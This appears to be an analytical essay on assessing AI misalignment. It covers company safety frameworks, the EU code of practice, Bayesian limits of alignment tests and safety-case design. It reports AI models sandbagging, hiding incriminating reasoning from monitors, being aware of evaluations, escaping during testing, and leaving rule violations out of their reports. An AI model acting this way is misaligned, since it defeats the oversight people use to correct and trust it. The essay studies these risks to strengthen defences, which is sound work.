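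OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, one of the company's leading models, sandbagged undetected when testers instructed it to underperform. Astra was also less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. These findings concern ability under instruction, so they don't show whether leading models sandbag of their own accord in real work. Anthropic says it found no cases of this when it monitored its model Opus 5 inside the company.

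Astra's lower monitorability also weakens the evidence that it is well aligned. When OpenAI simulated its use on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI identified that behaviour by judging the models' written reasoning, so Astra may have received fewer flags partly because its reasoning reveals less.

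Other tests measured Astra's actions. In one, OpenAI planted forbidden shortcuts in very hard hacking tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the shortcuts in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. A model that recognised the trap could also pass this test, and OpenAI lists evaluation awareness among the test's limitations. Still, hiding bad intentions in the reasoning and spotting a planted shortcut are different skills, so the two results together are better evidence than two simulations judged in the same way.

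### Why more passes stop helping

Suppose, for illustration, that every test has the same weakness: it cannot distinguish an aligned model from one that hides its misalignment. A model has a 90% chance of being aligned, an 8% chance of being openly misaligned, and a 2% chance of being misaligned but able to hide it. An aligned model passes each test 95% of the time and fails the rest through ordinary mistakes. An openly misaligned model passes 10% of the time, and a model that hides its misalignment passes 95% of the time, as often as an aligned one. For a given kind of model, the results of separate tests are independent.

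To update on two passes, multiply each starting probability by the chance of passing twice:

- Aligned: 0.90 × 0.95² = 0.81225
- Openly misaligned: 0.08 × 0.1² = 0.0008
- Misaligned and hiding it: 0.02 × 0.95² = 0.01805

These add up to 0.8311, and the two misaligned cases make up 0.01885 of that. The chance that the model is misaligned is therefore 0.01885 / 0.8311, or 2.27%. A third pass lowers it only to 2.18%.

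With more passes, the openly misaligned case shrinks towards nothing. The other two keep the same ratio, because every pass multiplies both by 0.95. The probability of misalignment therefore approaches

0.02 / (0.90 + 0.02) ≈ 2.17%

and no number of these tests can take it any lower.

An assessor could easily miss this floor by treating all misaligned models alike. Averaged over both kinds, misaligned models pass a test 27% of the time, so the assessor would multiply by 0.27 for each pass and get the figures in the last column.

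| Tests passed | Chance of misalignment | Chance if all misaligned models passed 27% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 3.06% | 3.06% |
| 2 | 2.27% | 0.89% |
| 3 | 2.18% | 0.25% |
| 10 | 2.17% | about 1 in 2.6 million |

The two methods agree after one test, so the mistake would not show up at first. Eckhardt and Lee's point about redundant programs applies here too, because models that can hide are like the hard inputs on which those programs tend to fail together.

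Training a model to pass the tests can raise the chance of misalignment that remains however many tests it passes. Suppose a developer retrains every openly misaligned model until it passes as often as an aligned one. If this aligns three quarters of them but teaches the rest to hide their misalignment, the overall chance of misalignment falls from 10% to 4%. But all the remaining misaligned models now pass as often as aligned ones, so further tests of this kind can't reduce the 4%.

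A sudden improvement in behaviour can be worrying. After evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) wrote that it could become more concerned about catastrophic misalignment if future models showed far fewer bad tendencies, because those models might have learned to evade detection.

### What would lower the floor

The floor falls only with evidence that a hidden misaligned model is less likely to produce than an aligned one. Suppose a new kind of check passes 95% of aligned models, half of the hidden misaligned ones, and still 10% of the openly misaligned ones. If the model passes this check after two ordinary tests, the chance of misalignment drops from 2.27% to 1.17%, which is lower than any number of further ordinary tests could bring it.

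One possible method is to weaken a model's awareness that it is being tested by altering its internal activity, then repeat the test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that in some cases the model became more likely to take misaligned actions. If a model's behaviour stayed the same, that would be evidence against hidden misalignment, provided the change had removed the awareness itself and not just the model's mentions of it.

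Monitoring a model in real work or replaying transcripts from real incidents could also help, because a model that behaves well only in tests would have fewer signs of a test to react to. But the monitor must still catch misbehaviour that the model may be trying to hide, and rare misbehaviour takes a lot of monitoring to find. According to METR, checking whether training has merely taught a model to evade a developer's monitoring requires deep access to internal systems, which outside testers don't usually get before a release.

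A different approach is to show that the model couldn't hide misalignment even if it were misaligned. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* tests whether a model can work out facts about its own situation and get around oversight, and argues that a model that fails these tests very likely can't scheme successfully. Anthropic similarly claims in its 2026 risk reports that its models lack strong covert capabilities. In the illustrative example, the floor would fall from 2.17% to 0.22% if evidence reduced the "able to hide it" share from 2% to 0.2% and moved the difference to "openly misaligned".

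But a test of stealth is a capability test, and a model that can sandbag could fail it on purpose. An assessor who relied on the low score would be assuming the good behaviour that the test was supposed to help establish. The result from Taylor and colleagues suggests that training the model on correct solutions to the stealth tasks before scoring it could partly solve this problem. However, they tried such training only on questions with clear right answers, and tasks that involve getting around human oversight seldom have them.

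## How company rules and the EU code connect capability thresholds to misalignment

Assessing a model's ability and inclination reduces risk only if somebody acts on the results. The largest AI companies have written rules about when they will act. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is in its second version, dated 15 April 2025. Google DeepMind works under version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April 2026. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has a chapter on safety and security. Companies can sign the code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

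OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it would revise its framework. One of its unreleased models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during testing, and another, Astra, seemed to be nearing the highest threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI was still using the existing thresholds in September, when it reported in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model to reach the highest one.

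| | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers action on misalignment? | Capability, mainly hacking | Capability: stealth, and skill at AI research | Capability combined with access and heavy use | Risk tiers that the provider bases on capability and, if it wishes, propensity |
| Where does propensity come in? | As evidence that safeguards are sufficient | In the assessment of remaining risk | In regular risk reports | In the search for risks and in evaluations |
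| Can good alignment results excuse high capability? | Yes, in principle on their own | Yes at the lower level; at the higher level they are one factor | Partly, within a broader argument | Partly, by lowering the estimated risk |
| Can low capability excuse bad alignment results? | Yes | Yes | Largely, but Anthropic still reports them | Partly, but propensity remains a separate source of risk |
| Do the rules consider interactions? | Yes, where hacking could defeat other safeguards | Yes, where AI research skill adds to several risks | Yes, including an overall risk assessment | Providers judge overall risk as well as each risk |

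### Why the rules start from capability

A model's capabilities are easier to measure than its inclinations. Evaluators can give a model a set of hacking tasks and compare its score with a threshold they chose beforehand, but they have no comparable test of whether it would sabotage its developer. One of OpenAI's conditions for closely tracking a category of risk is that evaluators can measure the capabilities behind it.

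Capability is also necessary for the harm, so an assessor who can show that a model lacks it needs no evidence about whether the model is inclined to cause harm. Google sets its critical capability levels by tracing the main foreseeable routes to severe harm and identifying the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause it. While models were weak, showing that they lacked the capability settled most cases. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models' limitations had until then given it confidence that they were safe to deploy.

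Capability thresholds also suited misuse, the risk that companies addressed first, because a person supplies the intent. According to Google DeepMind (2025), the first version of its framework dealt mainly with misuse. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, paired capability levels with the protections each would require. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, says the company also committed to pause if it couldn't put the protections in place in time.

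Some rules apply to any model above a capability threshold, whatever its inclinations. Applying them amounts to assuming the worst about those inclinations, as Shevlane and colleagues proposed. This is cautious as long as the capability test is accurate, so the companies add some margin for error. Google sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical levels, and OpenAI treats any single measurement of a capability as a lower bound. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical hacking ability in Astra, and several weeks later it concluded that Astra had it.

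### What triggers action

OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets a High and a Critical threshold for each. A model reaches the High threshold for cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. The cybersecurity threshold is the only High threshold that by itself requires safeguards against a misaligned model, and OpenAI must have them in place before it uses the model internally on a large scale. The High threshold for self-improvement requires only security controls.

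*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, calls the attention to internal misalignment a clear improvement but objects that only cybersecurity triggers these safeguards. OpenAI does list a misalignment report for models with High capability in any category that can also carry out long attacks without human direction, but only as a "potential response", not a requirement.

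If a model reaches Critical in any category, OpenAI is supposed to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards against both misalignment and misuse. In August, OpenAI halted only some development. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and put its largest planned run on hold, but some Astra training continued in environments that met new security rules.

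For misalignment, Google tracks stealth rather than hacking. A model reaches the "tracked capability level" if it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* added explicit criteria for accepting this risk. The previous version, from September 2025, had none and treated misalignment levels as exploratory.

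For more severe risks, Google uses two critical levels for AI research. A model reaches one if its use has substantially accelerated AI progress, and the other if it could replace any Google team working on AI capabilities at a similar cost.

Because the triggers differ, the two companies can treat the same model differently. A model that is excellent at hacking but poor at stealth would need misalignment safeguards at OpenAI, while Google's cyber threshold leads only to protections against misuse and theft. A stealthy model with mediocre hacking skills could trigger a misalignment assessment at Google but not at OpenAI.

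Anthropic's threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least moderate ability to act autonomously and deceptively. Together, these properties must make it plausible that the system could carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe, if it were directed towards that goal. Anthropic therefore assumes the inclination to sabotage when deciding whether a model meets the threshold. Because the threshold includes affordances, such as access to sensitive assets, the same model could meet it as a coding agent inside an AI company but not as a customer service chatbot.

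Under Anthropic's earlier policy, once a model crossed a threshold for AI research ability, the company had to make a case that it had dealt with the most pressing misalignment risks. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy introduced risk reports every three to six months, covering all publicly deployed models whether or not they cross a threshold.

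Under the EU code, providers define their own risk tiers, which must be based on capability and may also include propensity. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 as its public summary for the code, has three tiers for loss of control. A Tier 1 model might subtly underperform when told to, a Tier 2 model can reliably evade several methods of detection, and monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion by a Tier 3 model. The tiers describe what a model can do, so a model that constantly tries to evade oversight and fails would rank below one that could succeed but never tries. OpenAI calls the tiers exploratory, except for the parts that concern self-improvement.

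None of the three companies promises extra safeguards in response to misaligned behaviour alone. Anthropic comes closest, because it must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater misalignment risk than any model it has publicly analysed. A model's worse inclinations could be the reason for that greater risk. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* announced a separate process for investigating and disclosing misaligned behaviour, with six initial reports.

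### What a capability trigger misses

The Hugging Face break-in shows how an error about capability can remove protection against misalignment. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. Because the monitoring depended on OpenAI's judgment of the model's capability, one mistake defeated both the assumption that the model was too weak to cause trouble and the monitoring that should have caught any trouble.

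Suppose that safeguards stop 99% of harmful attempts, and that a capability test misses 5% of dangerous models. If the developer applies the safeguards to every model, 1% of attempts succeed. If it applies them only to models that the test flags, about 6% succeed (5% + 95% × 1%). Perfect safeguards would lower that only to 5%. If misaligned behaviour also triggered the safeguards, and this caught half of the dangerous models that the test missed, about 3.5% of attempts would succeed.

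OpenAI responded by greatly expanding monitoring, which it now requires for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It monitors every use of Astra that involves tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. The requirement still depends on a model's capability, but no longer on whether OpenAI correctly classifies the model as High or Critical.

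OpenAI also began requiring stronger evidence of alignment throughout training. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run has to wait while it gathers more of that evidence from smaller runs. This goes beyond the 2025 framework, because doubts about a model's alignment can now delay making it more capable as well as deploying it.

Capability thresholds also become less useful as models improve. Once every leading model is above the threshold, it no longer separates those that behave well from those that don't. Bad tendencies in models below the threshold may also get too little attention until a more capable successor shows them too.

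### What can excuse what

When OpenAI needs safeguards against a misaligned model, it first lists the plausible known ways the model could cause severe harm. For each one, it has to establish at least one of five claims.

| Claim | What it concerns | Evidence OpenAI suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of autonomous capability | Capability | Tests show that the model cannot carry out the harmful task by itself |
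| Value alignment | Propensity | Adversarial testing and past use turn up little sign of deception or scheming |
| Instruction alignment | Propensity | The model consistently follows instructions in large-scale, realistic use |
| Reliable system oversight | Whether anyone stops the harm | Monitors catch an agent deliberately trained to misbehave |
| System architecture | Affordances | Sandboxes and restricted permissions withstand testing |

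Since one claim can be enough, OpenAI could in principle justify deploying a very capable model that has good alignment results and no other safeguard against misalignment, or a badly misaligned model that lacks autonomous capability. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group still has to judge whether the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. The framework gives no figure for how sure they have to be.

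A developer that relies on a single claim has no backup if that claim is wrong. Claiming both that a model lacks a capability and that its values are aligned may add little protection, because a model that recognises tests could make the evidence for both claims unreliable. OpenAI plans to look for ways to overcome sandbagging, where a model hides its capabilities, or, failing that, to use a conservative upper estimate of the model's ability.

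The oversight claim is less exposed to this problem. OpenAI suggests training an agent to be as adversarial as possible, or having people play that part, and then checking whether the monitors catch the adversarial behavior. The result doesn't depend on the tendencies of the model OpenAI wants to deploy, but the test works only if the stand-in is at least as good as that model at evading monitors.

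Google has the most explicit exemption for well-aligned models. A model that reaches its stealth level can still be acceptable if Google judges it "very unlikely to possess the propensities" needed for a material risk of significant harm, though Google must still keep the model adequately secure. This exemption does not apply at the critical levels for AI research, where the harm could be severe. At those levels, Google considers evidence about propensity only alongside other factors, such as how effective the safeguards are, and requires a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

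The exemption applies to models that have just shown they may be able to evade oversight, and alignment tests are hardest to trust for these models. Accepting weaker evidence makes sense when less is at stake, but Google's rules would be safer if the evidence for the exemption had to include something hard for a stealthy model to fake.

Anthropic recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that their systems will not carry out catastrophic sabotage. While the risk is only plausible, the argument can rely heavily on the model's limited capabilities. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, developers will probably need some combination of restricted access, monitoring, capability tests and evidence that the model lacks the propensity to deceive or sabotage. Good alignment results can therefore form part of the argument, but no fixed rule determines how much they count. Anthropic recommends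 this standard for the whole industry but does not unconditionally commit to meeting it. It does firmly commit to reporting the capabilities, the propensities and its assessment of the risk.

The EU code lists capabilities, propensities and affordances separately as sources of systemic risk. The capabilities include evading human oversight and self-replication. The propensities include misalignment with human intent and collusion with other AI systems, and the affordances include access to tools and the degree of human oversight. Good alignment results could lower a provider's estimate of the chance of harm, but the code does not specify how much a lower propensity offsets a greater capability.

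Under the company rules, developers can much more easily cite low capability as a reason not to address misalignment than they can under the EU code. If a model reaches none of Google's capability levels, Google deems the risk acceptable regardless of the model's alignment test results. OpenAI's framework requires no safeguards against misalignment for models below its capability thresholds. Anthropic must still include alignment results in its risk reports, but it can cite the model's limited capabilities to explain why those results don't matter much yet.

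### How the rules treat interactions

OpenAI recognises that a model with High hacking ability that can also act autonomously for long periods might get around sandboxes and monitoring, and so undermine OpenAI's ability to track and reduce every other risk. This helps explain why hacking is the capability that triggers misalignment safeguards.

Google similarly treats skill at AI research as a factor that could increase risks from misalignment, misuse and wider social disruption, and in version 3.1 it merged its categories for research skill and misalignment. This doesn't guarantee that Google will assess misalignment and dangerous capability together, because a model could still have dangerous skill in another area, such as hacking, that Google assesses only for misuse.

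Anthropic is also concerned that a model working inside an AI company could influence how developers train its successors, or tamper with the results they use to judge safety. Once AI can automate research, Anthropic recommends "very high evidentiary standards" and careful analysis of whether AI systems have manipulated key evidence. Its risk reports must include an overall assessment as well as one for each threat. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) accordingly distinguishes automated research under human control from the same ability combined with dangerous goals.

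The EU code requires providers to determine whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable. Judging the overall risk requires them to combine risks, but the code leaves the method largely to them. None of the three companies commits to estimating how likely a dangerous capability and a dangerous propensity are to occur in the same model.

### One model under four sets of rules

A hypothetical model can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended networks, work unsupervised for days and evade basic oversight. Its developer relies on it heavily and lets it change most of the company's code. In alignment tests, the model breaks a task's rules in 3% of runs and sometimes leaves the violation out of its report. Testers find no sign that it has a long-term goal of its own.

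OpenAI would rate this model High for cybersecurity, so the company would need misalignment safeguards before using it widely. The model is clearly capable of autonomous work, and its rule-breaking and incomplete reports cast doubt on both alignment claims. OpenAI would probably have to show that its monitors can catch a more hostile model, or remove some of this model's access. If it did either, the 3% would have little further effect on the decision.

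At Google, the model would reach the stealth level, and the result would depend on how assessors interpreted the 3%. They might call it careless work that has little to do with undermining human control, or they might note that a model willing to conceal a small violation could conceal a larger one. If Google granted the exemption, it would need no misalignment safeguards beyond adequate security. Otherwise, it would assess the remaining risk and, if that was too high, add a safeguard such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. The model is not at a critical level for AI research, so Google would not need a full safety case for misalignment. It might need one for misuse before a public release because of the model's hacking skills.

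Anthropic's threshold would apply because of what the model can do, how much Anthropic relies on it and what it can access. Anthropic would have to describe the alignment results and the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. The 3% figure would not automatically require any particular safeguard. Removing the model's access to important code could bring it below the threshold without changing the model.

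Under the EU code, the developer would have to consider the hacking ability, the rule-breaking and the access to code as sources of risk. It would place the model in a tier that the developer had defined, add a safety margin, and justify its decision. OpenAI says that its own justifications also cover foreseeable conditions under which they might no longer hold. Here, those could include a rise in the 3% rate or access to more powerful tools.

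Now suppose the model is much weaker and falls below every capability threshold, but breaks the rules in 60% of runs. OpenAI's and Google's frameworks would require no misalignment safeguards. Anthropic would have to report the result if it deployed the model publicly, and under the EU code the rule-breaking would still count as a possible source of risk. Most assessors would not expect this model to cause a catastrophe, but they might reasonably want to know why it breaks the rules so often before anyone trains a stronger version the same way.

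### Should good alignment results relax a requirement?

Rules based only on capability waste information by ignoring good alignment results. If the harm needs both hazards, a developer that makes misalignment ten times less likely reduces risk as much as one that makes the dangerous capability ten times less likely, provided the other conditional probability stays the same. Under these rules, the first developer gets no credit. The rules also require the same expensive safeguards for well-behaved and badly behaved models, including monitoring that uses computing power equal to 20% of the amount monitored. Relaxing a requirement for models with good alignment results would reward companies for improving those results.

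However, the reward would also encourage companies to train models to pass the tests, which can teach models that are still misaligned to hide it. The company that benefits from the relaxation usually also judges the evidence. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review of the framework, considers the new version an improvement but criticises its continued reliance on internal judgement. A model that behaved well in one setting may also behave differently after further training or with new access.

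In the illustrative example of repeated tests, passes could lower the chance of misalignment from 10% to about 2.17% but no further, which suggests how far a company could relax its safeguards. If the chance of misalignment is 10%, safeguards that stop 99% of attempts leave a 0.1% chance that a model is misaligned and gets an attempt past them. To keep that chance at 0.1% when the chance of misalignment is 2.17%, the safeguards would still have to stop about 95% of attempts. If Google took "very unlikely" to mean less than 1%, no number of those tests would justify its exemption.

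Tightening the rules after bad test results is easier to justify than relaxing them after good ones. A model has little reason to fake misbehaviour. Tests can still raise false alarms, but these usually cause only some delay and extra monitoring, whereas false reassurance could remove the last protection against a catastrophe.

Alignment results also justify relaxing some requirements more than others. A well-aligned model is as dangerous as any other if a hostile government steals and retrains it, so alignment results are a poor guide to how well a company should protect its weights. They are more relevant to how much access the model gets and how often a person has to approve its actions. Monitoring should probably be among the last safeguards a developer removes, because without it the developer loses much of its evidence that the model still behaves well.

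## Safety arguments that treat the hazards separately

A developer that has tested a model's abilities and inclinations still has to combine the results into one argument that the model is safe enough to use. Engineers in other dangerous industries make such arguments in safety cases, which Britain's nuclear industry adopted in 1965. They usually divide the danger into parts and argue about each part separately. This is risky for a joint hazard, because the evidence about one part may be worthless if the argument about another part fails.

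### Four kinds of argument

Clymer, Gabrieli, Krueger and Larsen (2024) proposed in *Safety Cases* that AI developers adopt the method. They were concerned with catastrophes that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, and they described four kinds of argument that an AI system won't cause one:

- Inability: the system couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried.
- Control: the measures around the system would stop it.
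- Trustworthiness: the system could cause a catastrophe but will behave as intended.
- Deference: AI advisers with credible judgement consider the system safe.

To combine the arguments, a developer first divides the deployment into subsystems, such as the AI agents that do a particular job, and works out how each could cause a catastrophe by itself. The developer then argues that each route is unlikely, using whichever kinds of argument fit. Finally, the developer considers what the subsystems might do together, such as collude.

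Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely on inability while models were weak and on the other arguments as models improved. In 2024 UK AISI also thought capability evaluations were enough to rule out an irreversible loss of human control over the models of the time. Inability alone would rule out a joint hazard, but the makers of leading models such as OpenAI's Astra can no longer count on showing it.

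An inability argument addresses the capability hazard, and a trustworthiness argument addresses the propensity hazard. As with OpenAI's five claims, making both arguments adds little if they depend on the same tests. Looking for subsystems that collude won't reveal this shared dependence.

### A safety case with two branches

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) sketch a safety case that puts weapons-related capabilities and deceptive alignment on separate branches. A deceptively aligned model is, roughly, a misaligned one that behaves well to achieve its goals later.

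The three researchers, all at the University of York, draw their argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). A goal is a claim that the developer must establish, a strategy is a way to divide it into smaller goals, and a solution is the evidence at the bottom of the diagram, such as test results. The diagram also records definitions and assumptions. GSN is well established in other fields, and Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three quarters of British military aircraft had safety cases in this form.

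A GSN diagram is like a fault tree in reverse. It starts from a claim of safety and traces the smaller claims that would together establish it. Here the top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact in the setting where people use it. The strategy is to argue that the developer controls each hazardous event throughout development, deployment and later use.

The weapons branch concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) information that the model gives to users inappropriately or by mistake. The developer filters this information out of the training data, then uses RLHF and other training to reduce harmful output. It also uses monitoring, checks on users' identities, and written rules that help the system resist jailbreaks (attempts to get around its safeguards).

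In the deceptive-alignment branch, the developer trains the model to make its written reasoning a more faithful account of how it reaches its answers. Researchers inspect the model's internal workings to see how often it detected that it was being evaluated. Feakins and colleagues also cite deliberative alignment, the method Apollo Research and OpenAI tested, and monitoring for unfaithful reasoning. They leave the test results in both branches as an unspecified "X%", so the sketch shows how evidence might fit together and doesn't try to show that any model is safe.

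The branches have the same structure but share no evidence. Both include monitoring after release, but one monitors for weapons-related output and the other for unfaithful reasoning. Feakins and colleagues mark a place for the developer to state how confident it is that the list of hazardous events is complete and relevant. Neither branch includes an assumption about the other, and the diagram doesn't indicate that one event could undermine the evidence about the other.

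### If the model is deceptively aligned

An assessor can test the argument's structure by supposing that the deceptive-alignment branch is wrong and checking which evidence in the weapons branch still holds.

| Evidence in the weapons branch | If the model is deceptively aligned |
|---|---|
| The developer filtered the training data, and harmful output fell | The filtering still happened, but the measured fall means less because the model may have hidden what it knows |
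| RLHF reduced harmful output | Mostly fails, because the model may refuse in training and tests and behave differently elsewhere |
| Written rules withstood many hours of attempted jailbreaks | Partly holds if a separate system enforces the rules, though the testers faced a model that may not have been helping them |
| Monitoring catches harmful output | Holds only if the developer also tested the monitors against a model that was trying to evade them |
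| The developer checks users' identities and limits who can fine-tune the model | Holds, but restrains people and not the model |

If a model is deceptively aligned, the most reliable evidence is about its training data and its users. Evidence about the model's own behaviour, which includes most of the measurements, is much weaker. Deceptive alignment may not increase the danger, because such a model need not want to help anyone build a weapon, but it leaves the developer without a good estimate of that danger.

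The opposite failure would weaken the evidence less. If the filtering failed and the model knew a great deal about weapons, the findings about its reasoning and its awareness of tests would mostly still hold. But a deceptively aligned model could then do more harm, so a chance of deceptive alignment that had seemed acceptable might now be too high.

An illustrative calculation shows how much the missing link could matter. Suppose the developer accepts a 1% chance that the model is deceptively aligned. The weapons safeguards have a 0.1% chance of failing if it isn't and a 20% chance if it is. The overall chance that they fail is then

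99% × 0.1% + 1% × 20% ≈ 0.3%

This is three times the figure the developer would get by assuming an honest model. The chance that the model is deceptively aligned *and* the safeguards fail is 0.2%. Someone who multiplied 1% by 0.1%, taking one figure from each branch, would get 0.001%, which is 200 times too low.

The 1% is itself hard to establish. Feakins and colleagues read Apollo Research and OpenAI's experiment as an argument that training can reduce the risk of scheming from over 10% to under 1%, a level the developer might accept. But those percentages measure the share of test runs in which a model acted covertly, not the chance that the model is deceptively aligned.

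The safety argument has no branch for the joint hazard, in which a misaligned model uses its knowledge of weapons for its own ends. The weapons branch covers what the model tells its users, and the deceptive-alignment branch mostly covers whether the model's reasoning is honest. The developer could add the joint hazard as a third hazardous event, but would need evidence about what the model could do if it were misaligned, which neither existing branch supplies.

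### Stating assumptions between modules

Safety engineers already have a way to record links of this kind. The safety case for a large system such as an aircraft may be divided into modules, so that different teams can argue separately about parts such as the engines and the control software. Each module lists its assumptions about the others and the claims that they can rely on. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a module uses an "away goal" to refer to a goal in another module, and a contract records how one module's claim satisfies another's assumption. When a team changes its module, engineers check the contracts to see what else the change affects.

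In the York sketch, the weapons module would need an assumption such as "the model did not hide its abilities in the weapons tests, and it refuses harmful requests in real use as often as it did in testing". The alignment module would have to support exactly that claim. Its current goal, that the risk of deceptive alignment is "sufficiently controlled", is too vague. A developer might regard a 1% risk as sufficiently controlled, which would leave a 1% chance that the weapons tests provide very little evidence.

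Some of the evidence in the sketch could support both branches. Feakins and colleagues propose inspecting the model's internal workings for signs that it recognises evaluations, but only in the alignment branch. If researchers did the same during the weapons tests and found few such signs, the test results would be more credible.

Writing the assumptions down can also expose a circular argument. The alignment module may have to assume that the model isn't skilled enough to fool the alignment tests. Evidence for that would come from capability tests, which assume that the model isn't sandbagging. Each module would support the other, and the case would look complete even if both assumptions were false. The developer needs some evidence that doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. Scores measured after training the model on correct solutions, as in Taylor and colleagues' auditing game, might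 provide this.

### The criticism of earlier AI safety cases

Feakins and colleagues wrote their paper mainly to criticise earlier work on AI safety cases, including that of Clymer and colleagues. Their main objection is that this work concentrates on the decision to release a model and treats the model as safe because the developer found no problem in final tests. They argue that in aerospace, a system is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that a test flight without a crash would never be enough to show it was safe.

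Feakins and colleagues also object to several details. Clymer and colleagues suggested turning safety arguments into fixed standards, but a safety case is supposed to change with the system. They also suggested that reviewers consider a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues say that authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence have already reviewed and rejected risk cases. In another group's safety case for hacking, a claim rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why the evidence supports it. Feakins and colleagues argue that the record of safety cases in other industries is a reason to use them for AI only if AI developers adopt the methods that made them useful there. Otherwise, a developer could end up with "paper safety", a document that serves only to approve a decision already made. *The BIG Argument for AI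 Safety Cases* (2025) similarly describes the safety case as a shared way of managing safety, not just a document.

The table of surviving evidence partly supports their main complaint. Filtering the data and checking users are decisions about how to build and run the system, and deceptive alignment weakens them less than it weakens the test results. However, engineers understand how a design change affects an aircraft far better than anyone understands how a training method affects a model's goals. AI developers therefore have to rely on tests more than aircraft makers do, even if they document every decision.

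Feakins and colleagues also criticise a proposal to write separate safety cases for different stages, such as pretraining, because those stages affect one another. The same objection applies to their own diagram, which keeps the stages together but separates two hazards that also affect one another.

### The three arguments that Anthropic gave up

In October 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on the sabotage risk of Claude Opus 4, a model it had released that May. Anthropic (2025) defined sabotage risk as the risk that a model's misaligned autonomous actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It concluded that this risk was very low but not completely negligible.

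Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) describe *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as practice. The company's policy did not yet require such a document. They called it a "risk report" rather than a "safety case" because they were describing the existing level of risk, not arguing that it was below a limit set in advance.

In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Samuel Bowman (2025) says the team first planned three largely independent arguments. One was that Opus 4 wasn't capable enough to commit catastrophic sabotage. To stand on its own, this argument has to assume that nobody is monitoring the model or trying to stop it. Bowman says that under this assumption current models can do "a lot of quite scary things", so the argument is doubtful for simple forms of sabotage.

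The alignment argument was that the model would never intentionally commit catastrophic sabotage. Bowman thinks this almost works, because he is fairly convinced that current models have no hidden malign intentions. But the team couldn't rule out that an unusual context would make the model act out of character and also give it a chance to do damage. The team had good evidence against pervasive misalignment, which appears across most inputs, but weaker evidence against context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in particular situations.

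The third argument was that even if the model attempted sabotage, Anthropic would notice and intervene before it caused serious harm. Bowman believed developers knew what this would take. But none of the leading companies had all the necessary infrastructure, and there were still difficult trade-offs involving privacy and response time.

Making each argument stand alone also discards useful information. Fairly simple monitoring may be enough for a model that is bad at hiding what it does, but a separate monitoring argument can't rely on that weakness. Anthropic's final argument does rely on it, which makes the case more convincing but its parts less independent.

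Suppose each of the three arguments has a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. If any one of them were enough to show safety, the case would fail only if all three were wrong, which has a 0.1% chance of happening. In the report Anthropic published, however, its capability findings, alignment findings and safeguards are "all load-bearing". If the case needs all three, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. One mistake would not necessarily make the model dangerous, but the developer could no longer rely on its safety case.

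### Nine pathways

The team replaced the three arguments with a few dozen smaller claims and applied them to nine risk pathways. A risk pathway is a concrete route from a model's action to severe harm. Each of Anthropic's pathways ends in an intermediate outcome, such as corrupted safety research, that could lead to a catastrophe later.

Three of the claims apply to most pathways:

- Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that require more than tens of minutes of autonomous work.
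- On complex tasks, it can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when told to. In other words, its covert capability is weak.
- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one interaction to the next, though it may still do something clearly misaligned in rare, isolated contexts.

How much these claims help depends on what the pathway requires. If the model would have to act badly very often, it would have to be pervasively misaligned, and the claim about stable goals is strong evidence against that. If it would have to do something complicated without anyone noticing, its unreliability and weak covert capability matter more.

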